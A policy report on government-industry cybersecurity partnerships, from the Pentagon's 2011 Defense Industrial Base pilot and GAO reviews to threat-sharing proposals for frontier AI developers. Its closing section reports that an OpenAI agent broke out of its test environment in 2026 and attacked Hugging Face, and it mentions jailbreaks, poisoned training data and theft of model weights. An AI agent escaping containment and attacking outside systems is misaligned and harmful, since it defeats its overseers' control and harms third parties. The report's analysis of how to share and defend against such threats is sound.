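The Defense Department extended its Defense Industrial Base cyber pilot to mid-November 2011, according to CIO Insight's *Pentagon Extends, Expands Defense Industrial Base Cyber-Pilot* (2011), and commissioned a review from Carnegie Mellon University. It gave the review to Congress in January 2012 but did not publish it, so the findings are known from a Washington Post story and other outlets' summaries of it. Nextgov's *DHS takes key role in DOD cybersecurity program* (2012) reports that the pilot detected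 52 incidents of malicious activity, only two of them using NSA's data. ExecutiveGov adds that the companies did not already have the data that led to those two detections.

The reviewers also found that NSA's signatures were at first "stale when deployed," according to the Benton Institute's *Cyber defense effort is mixed, study finds*. But they concluded that carriers could be trusted with the data and that companies with weaker defenses could benefit most.

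Lynn's "hundreds" and the reviewers' 52 are hard to reconcile. He may have counted every blocked email, while they grouped related emails into incidents. His count also did not separate out the attacks that the companies would have stopped anyway. The reviewers' comparison was better because it tested each detection against what the company already had. But it could not cover attacks that everyone missed, and a detection does not prove that the attack would have done damage.

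### What two extra detections were worth

The government's marginal value was the 2 attacks out of 52 (3.8 percent) that companies caught only because of its help. The Pentagon later counted 17 participating companies, which works out to one extra detection for every 8.5 companies.

The pilot's cost does not appear to be public. Whatever it was, the cost per extra detection was 26 times the cost per detection, because 2 of the 52 detections were extra. For example, a total of $2.6 million, including the carriers' fees and officials' time, would come to $50,000 per detection and $1.3 million per extra detection.

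The pilot could still have been worth the money. Lynn said intruders had already stolen data on aircraft avionics and satellite communications from defense companies. If each attack had a chance *p* of succeeding undetected and would then have caused a loss *L*, two extra detections are worth 2 × *p* × *L*. The table uses an invented loss of $50 million per successful attack.

| Chance that a missed attack would have succeeded | Expected loss avoided | Result at a cost of $2.6 million |
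|---|---|---|
| 1% | $1 million | Not worth it |
| 2.6% | $2.6 million | Breaks even |
| 10% | $10 million | Worth it |

The 3.8 percent estimate is also imprecise. If the 52 incidents were a random sample of the attacks such companies face, the true share could plausibly be from 0.5 to 13 percent.

The result probably understates what smaller companies would have gained, because the participants included Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman, which had their own analysts and threat data. Suppose NSA's signatures matched 20 of the 52 attacks and a large contractor's own data already covered 18 of those 20. The signatures would then add two detections. A small contractor whose data covered only five of the 20 would gain 15 from the same signatures.

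NSA's later figure of 94 percent for suppliers of US forces in Europe is consistent with the review because it includes any threats that the suppliers' other defenses would have stopped anyway.

### Expansion without a second test

Officials responded to the review by trying to fix and expand the program. DHS took over communications with the carriers in early 2012. Keith Alexander, then head of US Cyber Command and NSA, acknowledged early shortcomings but said officials had applied the lessons, according to Defense Daily's *Cyber Command Chief Says DIB Pilot Has Taught DoD...*. He said companies benefited because they could not always see what attackers were trying to do.

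In April 2012, defense officials called the sharing program a success and said more companies were clamoring to join. Federal News Network's *Pentagon nears expansion of cyber information sharing effort* (2012) reported that they planned to expand it from 37 companies to about 200. The 37 presumably included some that received threat information without the carriers' filtering.

Demand for the pilot is weak evidence that it improved security, and five of its 17 companies withdrew during testing, as did one service provider, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon cyber-threat sharing program lost participants* (2012). A Pentagon spokesman said the five had moved their resources to other priorities. Participating companies had to pay the carriers to scan their traffic, and four of the five were considering a version that would send them the signatures directly. That suggests they objected more to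 the carriers' role or price than to the data.

NSA had a good chance to repeat the test in 2020, when it piloted protective DNS with small and midsize contractors, the kind of company the Carnegie Mellon reviewers expected to gain most. FCW's *NSA launches pilot program to secure defense contractors* (2020) reported that six weeks in, Anne Neuberger, who then led the agency's cybersecurity work, said "we certainly see that secure DNS has an impact." She cited the malicious activity the service had blocked but did not say how many companies were involved. NSA has since enrolled about 1,000 companies in its free services, but it does not appear to have published a count of threats that their existing defenses would have missed.

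### What Homeland Security and the sector agencies record

DHS has had many chances to learn what its help achieves. With owners' consent, its advisers visit dams, plants and other sites to look for weaknesses. They did 2,195 security surveys and 655 vulnerability assessments in fiscal years 2009 to 2011, according to a GAO summary reposted by the Center for Regulatory Effectiveness (2012). DHS could not say how many of these covered its highest-priority sites because its databases did not match. GAO later found that DHS offices had conducted or required thousands of assessments from 2011 to 2013 but could not combine them because the offices used different methods.

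DHS kept no systematic record of why owners refused visits and did not require its advisers to write the reasons down, according to ASIS International's *DHS Doesn't Know Why CIKR Stakeholders Don't Participate in Voluntary Security Assessments* (2012). GAO therefore surveyed the advisers about which reasons they often heard.

GAO told a Senate committee in March 2014 that DHS had asked owners who took part in its surveys and assessments how the visits had affected their security. But DHS did not ask why they had made some improvements and not others, so it could not tell whether cost, doubt about the threat or something else had prevented the rest. DHS was also late with 60 percent of its survey results and 84 percent of its assessment results in fiscal 2011. Any improvements an owner made before the results arrived could not have come from the written findings.

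The table gives the latest status GAO reported in its 2014 testimony, a 2016 follow-up and its February 2023 report on the sector agencies.

| Problem GAO identified | Latest reported status |
|---|---|
| No systematic record of why owners declined visits (2012) | DHS began tracking refusals in October 2013 |
| No record of why owners did or didn't make improvements (2012) | DHS said by March 2014 that it had changed its follow-up questions |
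| No way to compare sites that joined regional assessments with sites that did not (2013) | DHS was considering options in March 2014 |
| No outcome measures for protecting communications networks (2013) | DHS was working on plans with industry in March 2014 |
| No assessment of how well CISA's support for the communications sector worked (2021) | Not implemented as of December 2022 |
| No methods in six departments for judging their sectors' cybersecurity efforts (2018) | Not fully implemented as of December 2022 |

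GAO had not verified all of DHS's progress when it testified in 2014.

For the 2023 report, GAO questioned the agencies responsible for all 16 sectors. Only the Environmental Protection Agency said it tracked its own effectiveness. Officials for nine other sectors said they collected some feedback, and those for the remaining six reported neither.

CISA told GAO it would develop measures of effectiveness and publish them in a new national plan, but in October 2022 it had no date for the plan. It was also preparing surveys that would ask companies whether they intended to act on the information they received. The surveys would be better than counting meetings, but an engineer who intends to fix a flaw may never get the money or time to do it.

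Part of the problem comes from the voluntary model. Officials for 11 sectors told GAO that voluntary participation made their work harder, in part because it limited the information they could collect. An agency that cannot require owners to report what they did has trouble finding out whether its advice worked. GAO has been pointing out this difficulty since 2001. When it made a separate call for outcome measures in information sharing, the White House objected that no validated measures existed.

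### What academic researchers have measured

Direct evidence on whether ISAC members suffer fewer breaches is scarce, but researchers have studied two related kinds of sharing.

Bouwman, Le Pochat and colleagues (2022), in *Helping hands*, tracked a volunteer group that formed to fight online crime during the pandemic. It had more than 4,000 members, and they describe it as the largest volunteer community of its kind known at the time. Its members compiled a list of malicious domains that anyone could use for blocking. The researchers checked how many of these domains were already in existing abuse-detection systems when the group listed them.

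| Domains on the list | Already known | New |
|---|---|---|
| All domains | 58.4% | 41.6% |
| Domains related to COVID-19 | 25.1% | 74.9% |

The group mostly collected what industry sources had already found, so it added most on COVID-19, the subject it had formed to cover. But *Helping hands* found that only 1.4 to 3.6 percent of the list concerned COVID-19. The group's vetting kept false alarms low but pushed the list toward ordinary phishing, which other defenses already handled. The study measured the list's coverage but did not track whether attackers broke into fewer of the organizations that used it.

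Sunil Wattal and his colleagues measured breaches for a different kind of sharing, through exchanges that let hospitals share patient records electronically. *Does Sharing Make My Data More Insecure?* covers more than 3,000 US hospitals from 2010 to 2015, some of which joined such exchanges. Wattal reports that joining cut a hospital's likelihood of a breach by 35 percent. Another summary of the paper gives the reduction as 1.7 percentage points, or 43 percent, which implies that about 4 percent of hospitals would otherwise have had a breach.

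The researchers compared the change at hospitals that joined with the change at similar hospitals that did not. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes any trend that affected both groups. They also used statistical techniques to address the possibility that safer hospitals were more likely to join.

These exchanges carried medical records rather than threat warnings, so the result is weak evidence about ISACs. Hospitals that joined also installed more security software, and the benefit was larger in states with laws on the security of exchanges. The result may therefore support binding rules as much as voluntary cooperation. It is useful here mainly because it shows that researchers can estimate how membership affects breaches when they have several years of data on thousands of organizations.

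### Why breaches are a difficult measure

Most partnerships don't have thousands of members. Suppose 4 percent of companies suffer a breach each year and joining a partnership cuts that to 2.3 percent, about the improvement in the hospital study. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference in one year, at the usual level of statistical significance, researchers would need about 1,650 members and 1,650 similar nonmembers. Among 17 companies, the expected number of breaches would fall from 0.7 to 0.4 a year, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

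Companies also choose whether to join. Those with strong security teams may be more likely to join, which would make a partnership look effective even if it does nothing. Others may join because they have just suffered a breach or know that spies want their designs. Neuberger said in 2020 that the contractors in NSA's pilot were targets because they built weapons technology. Comparing those contractors with ordinary manufacturers could make a useful service look harmful.

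Better detection can also distort the count. Suppose a group of companies suffers 100 breaches a year and detects 40 percent of them, so it records 40. After joining a partnership, it suffers only 70 but detects 80 percent, so it records 56. Recorded breaches have risen by 40 percent even though actual breaches have fallen by 30 percent.

Much of the remaining evidence is secret. Companies have reasons not to disclose breaches, and agencies classify the data that would show where a warning came from. Even the Carnegie Mellon review, which reported on a whole program's performance, was not made public. Hospitals are easier to study partly because federal law requires them to report large leaks of patient records.

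### A test that agencies could run

An agency could avoid many of these problems by measuring things that happen often and enrolling companies in random order. Suppose 200 contractors apply for a free service that can take only 100 at a time. A lottery puts half of them in the service in January and the other half in July. Until July, the agency can compare the two groups' median time to fix a serious flaw, since the contractors still waiting show what would have happened without the service.

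| Group | Six months before January | January to June | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enrolled in January | 30 days | 18 days | −12 days |
| Waiting until July | 30 days | 25 days | −5 days |

Companies using the service got 12 days faster, but the waiting companies got five days faster without it, perhaps because a software supplier made its updates easier to install. The service's effect is therefore seven days, not the 12 that a simple before-and-after comparison would give. The result will be more convincing if the waiting companies also speed up by about seven days after they join in July.

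Time to patch is a better measure than breaches because it provides much more data. At a 4 percent annual breach rate, 200 companies would have about eight breaches a year. If each company fixed 20 serious flaws, there would be 4,000 repair times to measure.

Patching is only one part of security, so the agency should also hire a red team, testers who attack a network with its owner's permission. They would attack every company's network before January and again in June, and record how long it took to reach a valuable target, such as a server of design files. The testers should not know which companies had enrolled, and the companies should not know the test dates, or they might fix problems just before the test.

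The agency should also repeat the Carnegie Mellon comparison by logging each threat it helped block and checking whether the company's existing tools would have caught it. It could then calculate the cost of each extra detection.

NSA already has part of this system. Its penetration testing service had found 50,000 weaknesses at 200 defense contractors, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *1000 DoD Contractors Now Covered by NSA's Free Cyber Services Program*. The service retests after a company fixes something, and NSA says it gives the company proof that the fix worked. The agency could use those results as before-and-after scores, but it would need to compare them with results from companies still waiting for the service. It would also need separate testers, because a company that fixes only what one tool finds will score well on that tool.

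The lottery would understate the real effect because companies in the waiting group would still receive some of the benefits. Officials could not ethically withhold a warning from a waiting company under attack, and some help would reach everyone, for example when NSA tells a software maker about a flaw and the maker fixes it for all users. A lottery also suits services with many users better than a single council for a whole sector or a small forum like the ESF. CISA could open ANCHOR-CI's regional councils in random order, although there may be too few regions for a clear result.

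### How much the missing evidence matters

Defenders of partnerships can fairly reply that a lack of evidence does not show that partnerships fail. How much it should lower confidence depends on how likely the evidence was to appear if they worked. Suppose a partnership has an even chance of working, and a public study would show success only 10 percent of the time if it did. If no such study appears, the chance that the partnership works should drop only from 50 to about 47 percent. If agencies measured outcomes routinely, so that a study would show success 80 percent of the time, the absence of one would lower the chance to about 17 percent.

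The record on outcomes is much closer to the first case, so it does not show that the partnerships have failed. But agencies have some control over what gets measured and published, and officials have been quick to announce good news. Lynn and Neuberger both praised their pilots within weeks of the start, while the department kept the more critical review of Lynn's pilot private. Readers can reasonably be somewhat more skeptical of an agency that reports protecting billions of devices but does not publish the number of extra detections.

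Defenders can also say that counting detections misses much of what partnerships do. The IT-ISAC argues that its value goes beyond information sharing. Trusted contacts may help a company recover faster after an attack, and tips from companies may help the government disrupt hackers abroad, but neither would appear in a contractor's detection log. Officials could measure some of these benefits, for example by timing how long companies inside and outside an ISAC take to reach the right federal expert during an exercise.

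How much evidence a partnership needs depends on the decision it is used to justify. A small contractor gives up little more than staff time to use NSA's free filter, so modest evidence is enough to justify enrolling. An official who cites a voluntary partnership as a reason not to regulate an industry is asking the public to bear the risk that it doesn't work, and should have evidence that it improves security.

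## Which sector characteristics predict a working partnership

Agencies rarely measure security outcomes, so evaluators who compare sectors mostly ask the easier question of why companies in some industries organize and plan with the government while others barely begin. GAO's 2006 study is the best early evidence because it covered every sector just as DHS was asking all of them to form councils.

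### What GAO found in 2006

In its structured interviews with agencies and industry leaders, GAO asked about each sector's protection plan as well as its councils.

The nuclear and health care sectors were near opposite extremes in how readily they formed partnerships. GAO described the nuclear sector as homogeneous, with a long history of collaboration. Its plan was nearly finished by August 2006, partly because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had already told operators what security it expected. Health care consisted of thousands of organizations, including hospitals, clinics and drug companies, that had little to do with one another from day to day. Its industry council started in 2003 and had to reorganize in 2006. A health department official said that some drug companies had vigorous protection programs, but for their own purposes, such as preventing industrial espionage. Most of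 the sector had few strong, lasting incentives to work together.

Commercial facilities had a similar problem, because casinos, stadiums, raceways and office buildings had not worked together before DHS put them in one sector. More than 200 company representatives joined the council, which set up eight subcouncils. In May 2006 the sector's plan was still an outline, while the banking council, formed in 2002, was already working on how to keep the financial system running through a disaster.

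Ten of the 17 sectors had formed at least one council before DHS drafted its national plan. They told GAO that they had seen a need to work together on weaknesses that could cost them money. But an early start was not enough for health care, which was among the ten, going by GAO's dates. Telecommunications was not among them because its councils date from May 2005, yet GAO counted it as a mature sector. Phone companies had long worked with power and technology companies to keep services running in emergencies, and that habit seems to have mattered more than the founding date.

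Long relationships with regulators also helped. Representatives of the banking and nuclear power sectors said their companies were already used to dealing with the federal government. Thirteen government councils and ten industry councils said that earlier relationships, whether through regulation or informal contact, had made it easier to write their plans.

Other factors that people praised cannot explain why some sectors had stronger partnerships than others, because nearly all sectors had them. Representatives in 15 of the 17 sectors said it had helped that companies recognized the need to share information, and DHS made contractors available across the sectors to arrange meetings and help draft documents.

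The obstacles came from the government's behavior as well as the makeup of the sector. The first three rows of the table concern forming a council, and the last concerns writing a plan.

| Obstacle | Government councils naming it (of 17) | Industry bodies naming it (of 15) |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty building a partnership with DHS | 3 | 8 |
| Companies' reluctance to share sensitive information | 6 | 5 |
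| No earlier working relationships | 4 | 4 |
| A diverse membership | 3 | 5 |

Industry leaders complained that DHS staff kept changing and did not understand how their sectors worked. A DHS director replied that turnover should not affect how councils were formed, because the department's guidance stayed the same whoever held the post, but conceded that it could damage the trust the partnerships would later depend on.

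GAO relied on what council leaders and officials said and did not measure how similar a sector's companies were. Those leaders and officials may have blamed differences among companies for a slow start that had other causes.

### The 2013 study of communities of interest

*Addressing Public Risks* (May and Koski, 2013) examines how the government can get companies to act on widely dispersed risks without forcing them. It looks at whether drawing companies' attention to a threat and planning with them produced "communities of interest" that pursue common solutions. According to the Congressional Research Service, May and Koski found that fewer than half of the 16 sectors had strong communities actively working on infrastructure protection. The strongest communities were in sectors where a strong trade or professional association brought together companies that each faced a relatively specific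 threat.

A trade association can organize meetings, and a threat gives companies a reason to attend them. Many trade associations backed the first food industry ISAC, but it closed in 2008 with no threats to report, as May and Koski's study would predict. May and Koski also found that sectors differed in how likely they were to keep up their efforts. CSIS similarly argues that a sense of urgency bonds companies and officials and that partnerships go through weak and strong periods.

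### Offshore and onshore oil and gas

Sectors differ in so many ways that it is hard to tell which difference matters. Oil and gas allows a narrower comparison, between offshore and onshore producers. They do related work, share a trade association, the American Petroleum Institute (API), and have the same lead agency, the Department of Energy, but federal agencies regulate offshore production much more heavily. Humphreys (2021), in the Congressional Research Service report *Critical Infrastructure Risk Management*, found that partnerships were generally most developed in the parts of the industry with a history of federal oversight.

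In 2011, a year after the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, the American Petroleum Institute and other industry groups founded the Center for Offshore Safety. The center collects incident reports, safety figures and the results of outside audits, and has published such data and shared it with regulators. The Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement, which regulates offshore production, says it has used the data in its oversight.

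In 2003, eight years before the offshore center was founded, the federal workplace safety agency and industry started an onshore network in South Texas to reduce injuries and deaths. Its members meet regularly to compare practices. But Humphreys found no sign that onshore programs had produced comparable partnerships or public safety data.

API's documents on managing risk follow the same pattern. The counts below come from Humphreys's list. Process safety means the design and safe operation of heavy machinery.

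| Part of the industry | Process safety | Physical security | Cybersecurity | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offshore production | 3 | 2 | 0 | 5 |
| Onshore production | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Refineries | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Fuel storage | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Pipelines | 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 |

Twelve of the 15 documents deal with process safety, the most heavily regulated type of risk. Humphreys suggests two reasons for this. An industry may want regulators to adopt its standards, as the offshore bureau had done with 125 of them by December 2020, or it may hope that a voluntary standard will persuade officials not to regulate. Both motives are weaker where nobody expects regulation.

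Existing rules can also make voluntary guidance a source of information for regulators. The Coast Guard's cybersecurity guidance for offshore operators is optional, but a company that used it would end up reporting its weaknesses to the Coast Guard under rules that already applied. The Department of Energy's self-assessment tool for energy companies has no such link to regulation, so companies can keep their results private.

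The gap between offshore and onshore may have mattered in at least one accident. After a drilling rig exploded in Oklahoma in 2018, the Chemical Safety Board, which investigates industrial accidents, noted that the well's operator had not used an API bulletin on well construction. The bulletin implied that it applied only offshore. The board thought that following the bulletin could have helped prevent the explosion, and noted that no regulation required such planning on land.

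The comparison has weaknesses, though. Offshore producers were already subject to federal rules before 2010 but founded their center only after the disaster, which may have mattered as much as the regulation. Offshore drillers also tend to be larger companies because drilling there is very expensive. And API's list shows what the industry wrote, not whether companies followed it.

### Six predictors and how they work

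Together, these studies suggest six characteristics that should make a partnership more likely to work.

The first characteristic is a small number of similar companies. They can agree on one plan and notice when one of them stops contributing. Five companies can all know one another, which is impossible for the more than 53,000 community water systems that GAO counted. Similar equipment also makes each warning useful to more members. In the earlier example of a ten-member ISAC, a report cost its author 3 units and saved each of the other nine members 1 unit. If only three of the nine used the same equipment, the report would save 3 units in total, the same as it cost, and the sector would gain nothing.

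Members of a partnership know what to work on when they all face the same specific threat. For example, a casino and a raceway know what to fix when a ticketing system they both use has a flaw, but not when they receive a general warning about terrorism.

Earlier regulation means companies and officials already know each other and have compulsory reports to discuss. It also gives companies a reason to cooperate, because they may want to influence or avoid the next rule.

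A strong association pays for work that no single company would do for the rest, such as drafting plans and passing warnings to members too small to attend meetings. In 2006, DHS was funding some of this work through a $2.2 million award to George Mason University for a little over two years of support to the industry councils and their cross-sector body.

Whether the company itself bears the harm matters because, under the underfunding argument, companies pay more readily to prevent their own losses than other people's.

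A trusted agency has staff who understand the industry and stay in their jobs. An engineer is more likely to describe a weakness to an official who will still be there next year.

Officials can change some of these conditions by keeping experienced staff in place or helping to fund an association, but they can't give hospitals the characteristics of drug companies.

### Finance, nuclear, health and water

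The table scores four sectors as they stood in 2006. A score of 2 means the characteristic was clearly present, 1 means it was partly present, and 0 means it was present little or not at all. The scores are judgments based mainly on what GAO reported.

| Characteristic | Finance | Nuclear | Health | Water |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few and similar companies | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Shared, specific threat | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
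| Earlier regulation | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Strong association | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Harm falls on the company | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Trusted agency | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Total (of 12) | 10 | 11 | 3 | 8 |

Finance gets 1 for similarity because it includes insurers and pension funds as well as banks. Health care gets 1 for regulation because its rules mostly concerned patients' care and privacy. It also gets 1 for association because each of its many associations spoke for only part of the sector. Water systems do similar work, but there are far too many of them for a 2. Most of the harm from a water failure falls on customers, who usually can't switch to another supplier. The nuclear industry gets 2 for association because it set up a safety body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island.

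The totals match each sector's progress. Nuclear and finance were well ahead, health care was still looking for members, and water was in between. The water industry's council had formed in September 2004, and its representative credited a culture of sharing information and decades of work with the Environmental Protection Agency.

Much of both the scores and the results came from GAO's descriptions, so this agreement is not an independent test. The equal weights are also arbitrary, and two of the rows overlap, since companies often came to trust an agency through years of regulation. Without the regulation row, the order stays the same, with totals of 8, 9, 2 and 6 out of 10.

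The list is less informative about ISACs. The nuclear sector had the highest score and health care the lowest, yet neither had an ISAC in July 2006. A small industry in close contact with its regulator may not need one.

Health care's score has also changed. By 2025 the sector had an active ISAC with trusted contacts at CISA. Hospitals and drug companies were no more alike than before, but they now shared a specific threat, ransomware. A new kind of attack can therefore raise a sector's low score within a few years.

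### Size, wealth and regulation

The predictors may partly reflect company size and wealth. Large companies can spare staff for council work, and the fees are small relative to their revenue. According to Humphreys, the oil and gas industry's ISAC charged companies with more than $15 billion in annual revenue $50,000 a year for its top package, less than a dollar for every $300,000 of revenue. Banks and nuclear operators might have active councils simply because they have the staff and money for them.

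But wealth alone isn't enough. Information technology has some of the richest companies in the world and is the sector most like frontier AI, yet it did badly in GAO's 2010 study. The table lists officials' ratings of companies in that study alongside the founding dates from 2006.

| Sector | Industry council formed | Services provided, according to officials in 2010 (of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Banking and finance | June 2002 | 6 |
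| Energy | June 2004 | 5 |
| Communications | May 2005 | 8 |
| Information technology | January 2006 | 1 |
| Defense industrial base | August 2006 | 6 |

The defense industry's council was the last to form of those GAO listed in 2006, but four years later it received as good a rating as banking's. The ratings suggest that a head start in 2006 was a poor guide to how companies would perform later, though five ratings, each from a single government council, can't establish a pattern.

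A sector made up mostly of small organizations can have a functioning council, as the water sector did. The water council's members in 2006 included national associations, the City of Portland's environmental bureau, and the Breezy Hill Water and Sewer Company. The associations may have provided what the small utilities could not afford.

Regulation is harder to separate from the other predictors. The Congressional Research Service notes that governments tend to impose rules where a failure could be catastrophic and the public is worried, as with nuclear meltdowns and airliner crashes. The same danger could lead companies to cooperate even without rules. Regulation also doesn't guarantee a working partnership. Transportation companies had dealt with federal regulators for years, but in August 2006 theirs was the only sector with private companies that still lacked an industry council. Officials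 blamed the sector's variety, since it includes aviation, shipping and trucking.

GAO compared only 17 sectors, too few to show statistically which characteristics predict a working partnership. Six characteristics that are each present or absent can combine in 64 ways, and several of the sectors had most of the characteristics at once.

Pipelines offer a better test because the rules changed while the companies stayed the same. Researchers could measure how often pipeline operators attended meetings and reported problems before and after the binding orders of 2021, then compare the change with that among onshore producers, which the orders did not cover. The Colonial attack alarmed pipeline operators at the same time, so some of any difference might be due to the attack rather than the rules.

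### Active councils or better security

The studies measured when councils formed, how far their plans had progressed, whether companies took part, and what standards an industry wrote. These all measure activity, so the six characteristics predict an active partnership, but not necessarily better security.

Offshore production gives a reason for doubt because it had the strongest partnership in the oil and gas comparison, yet GAO's *Offshore Oil and Gas* (2022) found that its regulator had done little about the risk of cyberattacks on more than 1,600 offshore facilities. The regulator started cybersecurity efforts in 2015 and 2020, but neither produced substantial results. It began a third in 2022, then paused it until the specialist hired to lead it knew enough about the subject. Officials told GAO that a cyberattack could have effects like those of the Deepwater Horizon disaster. The regulator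 finished a strategy by April 2024, but GAO still listed its recommendation as open in March 2026.

GAO evaluated the regulator and did not test the companies' systems, which may have been better protected than the bureau's record suggests. The Coast Guard had also given offshore operators its optional guidance. Still, a partnership built around preventing accidents did not lead to an equally strong federal effort against hacking. It would be safer to score a sector separately for each kind of risk.

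It is also hard to tell how much a partnership contributes to a sector's security. If nuclear plants are well protected, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's rules probably explain more of it than the sector's council does, even though the council is among the best organized. Strict regulation could produce both an active partnership and good security, without either causing the other.

Sectors with fewer rules depend more on voluntary cooperation, but they often lack the characteristics that make it succeed. In 2006, health care had thousands of dissimilar members and little history of working with the government on security, so it had more to gain from a partnership than the nuclear industry but was less able to build one. May and Koski see the central difficulty as dividing responsibility between government and companies for risks where protective action is hard to start and sustain.

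## Threat-sharing arrangements for frontier AI developers

The offshore oil partnership developed around accidents, and federal work to protect the industry from hacking lagged. A partnership for frontier AI could be just as lopsided, because proposals often merge two jobs. One is warning others about dangers that AI models create or reveal, such as software flaws that criminals could exploit. The other is protecting the developers themselves from theft and sabotage.

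### Warning others and protecting developers

Suppose an AI developer's model finds a flaw in the software that many hospitals use to store records. The developer knows about it first but can't fix it. The software's maker has to write a patch, and thousands of hospitals have to install it before attackers find the same flaw.

Suppose hackers working for a foreign government plan to break into a frontier AI developer's systems and copy its model's weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model without the developer's safeguards. The NSA may know about the plan before the developer does, and only a few companies need the warning.

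| | Warning others | Protecting developers |
|---|---|---|
| Who probably learns of the danger first | The developer, or a researcher using its model | An intelligence agency, or the developer's security team |
| Who has to act | Software makers and thousands of their customers | A few developers |
| Who suffers if nobody acts | Mostly outsiders | The developer, then the public if the thief misuses the model |
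| Main risk of sharing | Attackers learn of a flaw before the patch is ready | Rivals learn of a weakness, or spies learn how the agency knew |

One body could handle both patches and reports of attempted theft, but it would need different rules for each. A patch has to reach as many people as possible, while the details of an attempted theft may need to stay among a dozen security engineers.

Some threats harm both developers and the public. Chris Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' main industry body, told a House subcommittee in June 2026 that distillation gives a copy the original model's abilities but not its safeguards. The developer loses some of its advantage, and criminals can use any openly released copy without restrictions (Meserole, 2026, *The AI Security Landscape*).

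Warnings that embarrass the company giving them are the hardest to obtain. In the summer of 2026, an OpenAI agent broke out of its test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*, OpenAI and other developers later disclosed more breakouts, often weeks or months after they happened, and sometimes only after independent researchers had found them.

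### The AI-ISAC

In the AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told DHS to set up an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center (AI-ISAC) with the National Cyber Director's office and the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models. The center would share information about AI security threats "across U.S. critical infrastructure sectors." From that wording, it seems meant to warn banks, hospitals and utilities. But Cybersecurity Dive expected it to help AI companies share information with one another and with the government, which could also protect developers.

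The AI-ISAC would be the first ISAC for a particular technology, so its membership is less obvious than a water or banking center's. It could admit only the companies that build the most capable models, or every company that uses AI. Only a small group of developers could discuss an attempted theft in detail, but a group that included thousands of banks and hospitals would be better at spreading warnings.

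Nick Andersen, then CISA's head of cybersecurity, said at an industry event on February 3, 2026, that several agencies were still reviewing a draft memo on the center, which had no launch date. Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* reported that he called the draft a "pre-decisional memo" with a few options to consider. He said officials were looking for the right balance between government and industry leadership. They also wanted to avoid duplicating the work of private bodies, and to get the center right so that companies wouldn't later feel a need for "a separate, parallel group."

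By early December 2026, sixteen months after the Action Plan, nobody appears to have announced a launch, host or members for the AI-ISAC. Space ISAC took even longer to start operating, but it had a sponsor from the day Kratos announced it, while the AI-ISAC has no publicly known sponsor.

### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

The largest developers had already begun sharing information through the Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit launched in July 2023. Its members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. All six signed a voluntary sharing agreement, which the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* made public in March 2025. The last column of the table is a judgment about which job each category helps with.

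| Category | What members may share | Job it mainly serves |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities | Ways to defeat a model's safeguards or corrupt it, such as jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its rules) and poisoned training data | Both |
| Threats | Attempts to gain unauthorized access to a model or manipulate it, including who is responsible and how they work | Protecting developers |
| Capabilities of concern | Abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, or acting autonomously | Warning others, but only other members |

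The agreement covers only major risks to national security and public safety. Experts and lawyers from the member companies spent about a year settling its scope and legal protections. The Forum says the system keeps exchanges confidential, protects intellectual property and complies with antitrust law, but it does not appear to have published the agreement.

Antitrust law matters because the members compete. If one developer told the others that its new model can help design a toxin, and all six then delayed similar models, a customer might suspect them of agreeing to hold back products. Export rules are also a problem because showing controlled technical information to a foreign employee can legally count as an export. Meserole asked Congress for clearer guidance on both in June 2026, so the contract had evidently not removed all the doubt. He also wanted to know when the public could obtain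 information that companies voluntarily give agencies, which had worried members of the older councils too.

In its February 2026 *Progress Update*, the Frontier Model Forum reported that members had shared security weaknesses, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety procedures, and said this had supported their efforts to make their models safer. The Forum had also used the agreement to write guidance and build test data on dual-use prompts, which could serve either legitimate research or an attack.

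The update doesn't include the number of reports, a breakdown by member or an example of a company fixing something because of a warning. The Forum could measure whether warnings lead to fixes more easily than most ISACs can. It could try each shared jailbreak on every member's model on the day of the report and again a month later. If 60 of 100 jailbreaks worked on another company's model at first and only 15 still worked a month later, members had probably fixed something, although new versions of the models might have blocked some of them anyway. Running the same test on jailbreaks that members had not yet shared would help show how much of the drop was due to sharing.

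The members-only rule limits whom the agreement can warn. Hugging Face is not a member, so a report to the Forum would not have warned it that OpenAI's agents were attacking. xAI, which develops the Grok models, is not a member either. The Forum plans to try sharing with companies outside its membership, starting with other frontier developers, and to build more channels with governments as needed. It is not publicly known whether members told one another about the 2026 breakouts before telling the public.

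### Gold Eagle, the group announced in July 2026

President Trump's order of June 2, 2026, gave the Treasury 30 days to form an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse with AI developers and infrastructure operators, who would take part voluntarily. The clearinghouse would be a separate group with a narrower job, which is to coordinate the search for software flaws, check which ones are real, and set priorities for fixing them. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), requires the Treasury to consult the National Cyber Director, NSA and CISA.

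The White House (2026) announced the clearinghouse, Gold Eagle, in July, about six weeks after the order, and credited the Treasury, CISA and the Defense Department with the work. The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities* reported that the Treasury houses it, but SC Media noted that officials had not said who would run it day to day. CISA appears to do much of the practical work. It launched the reporting software with the Treasury in August, according to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*.

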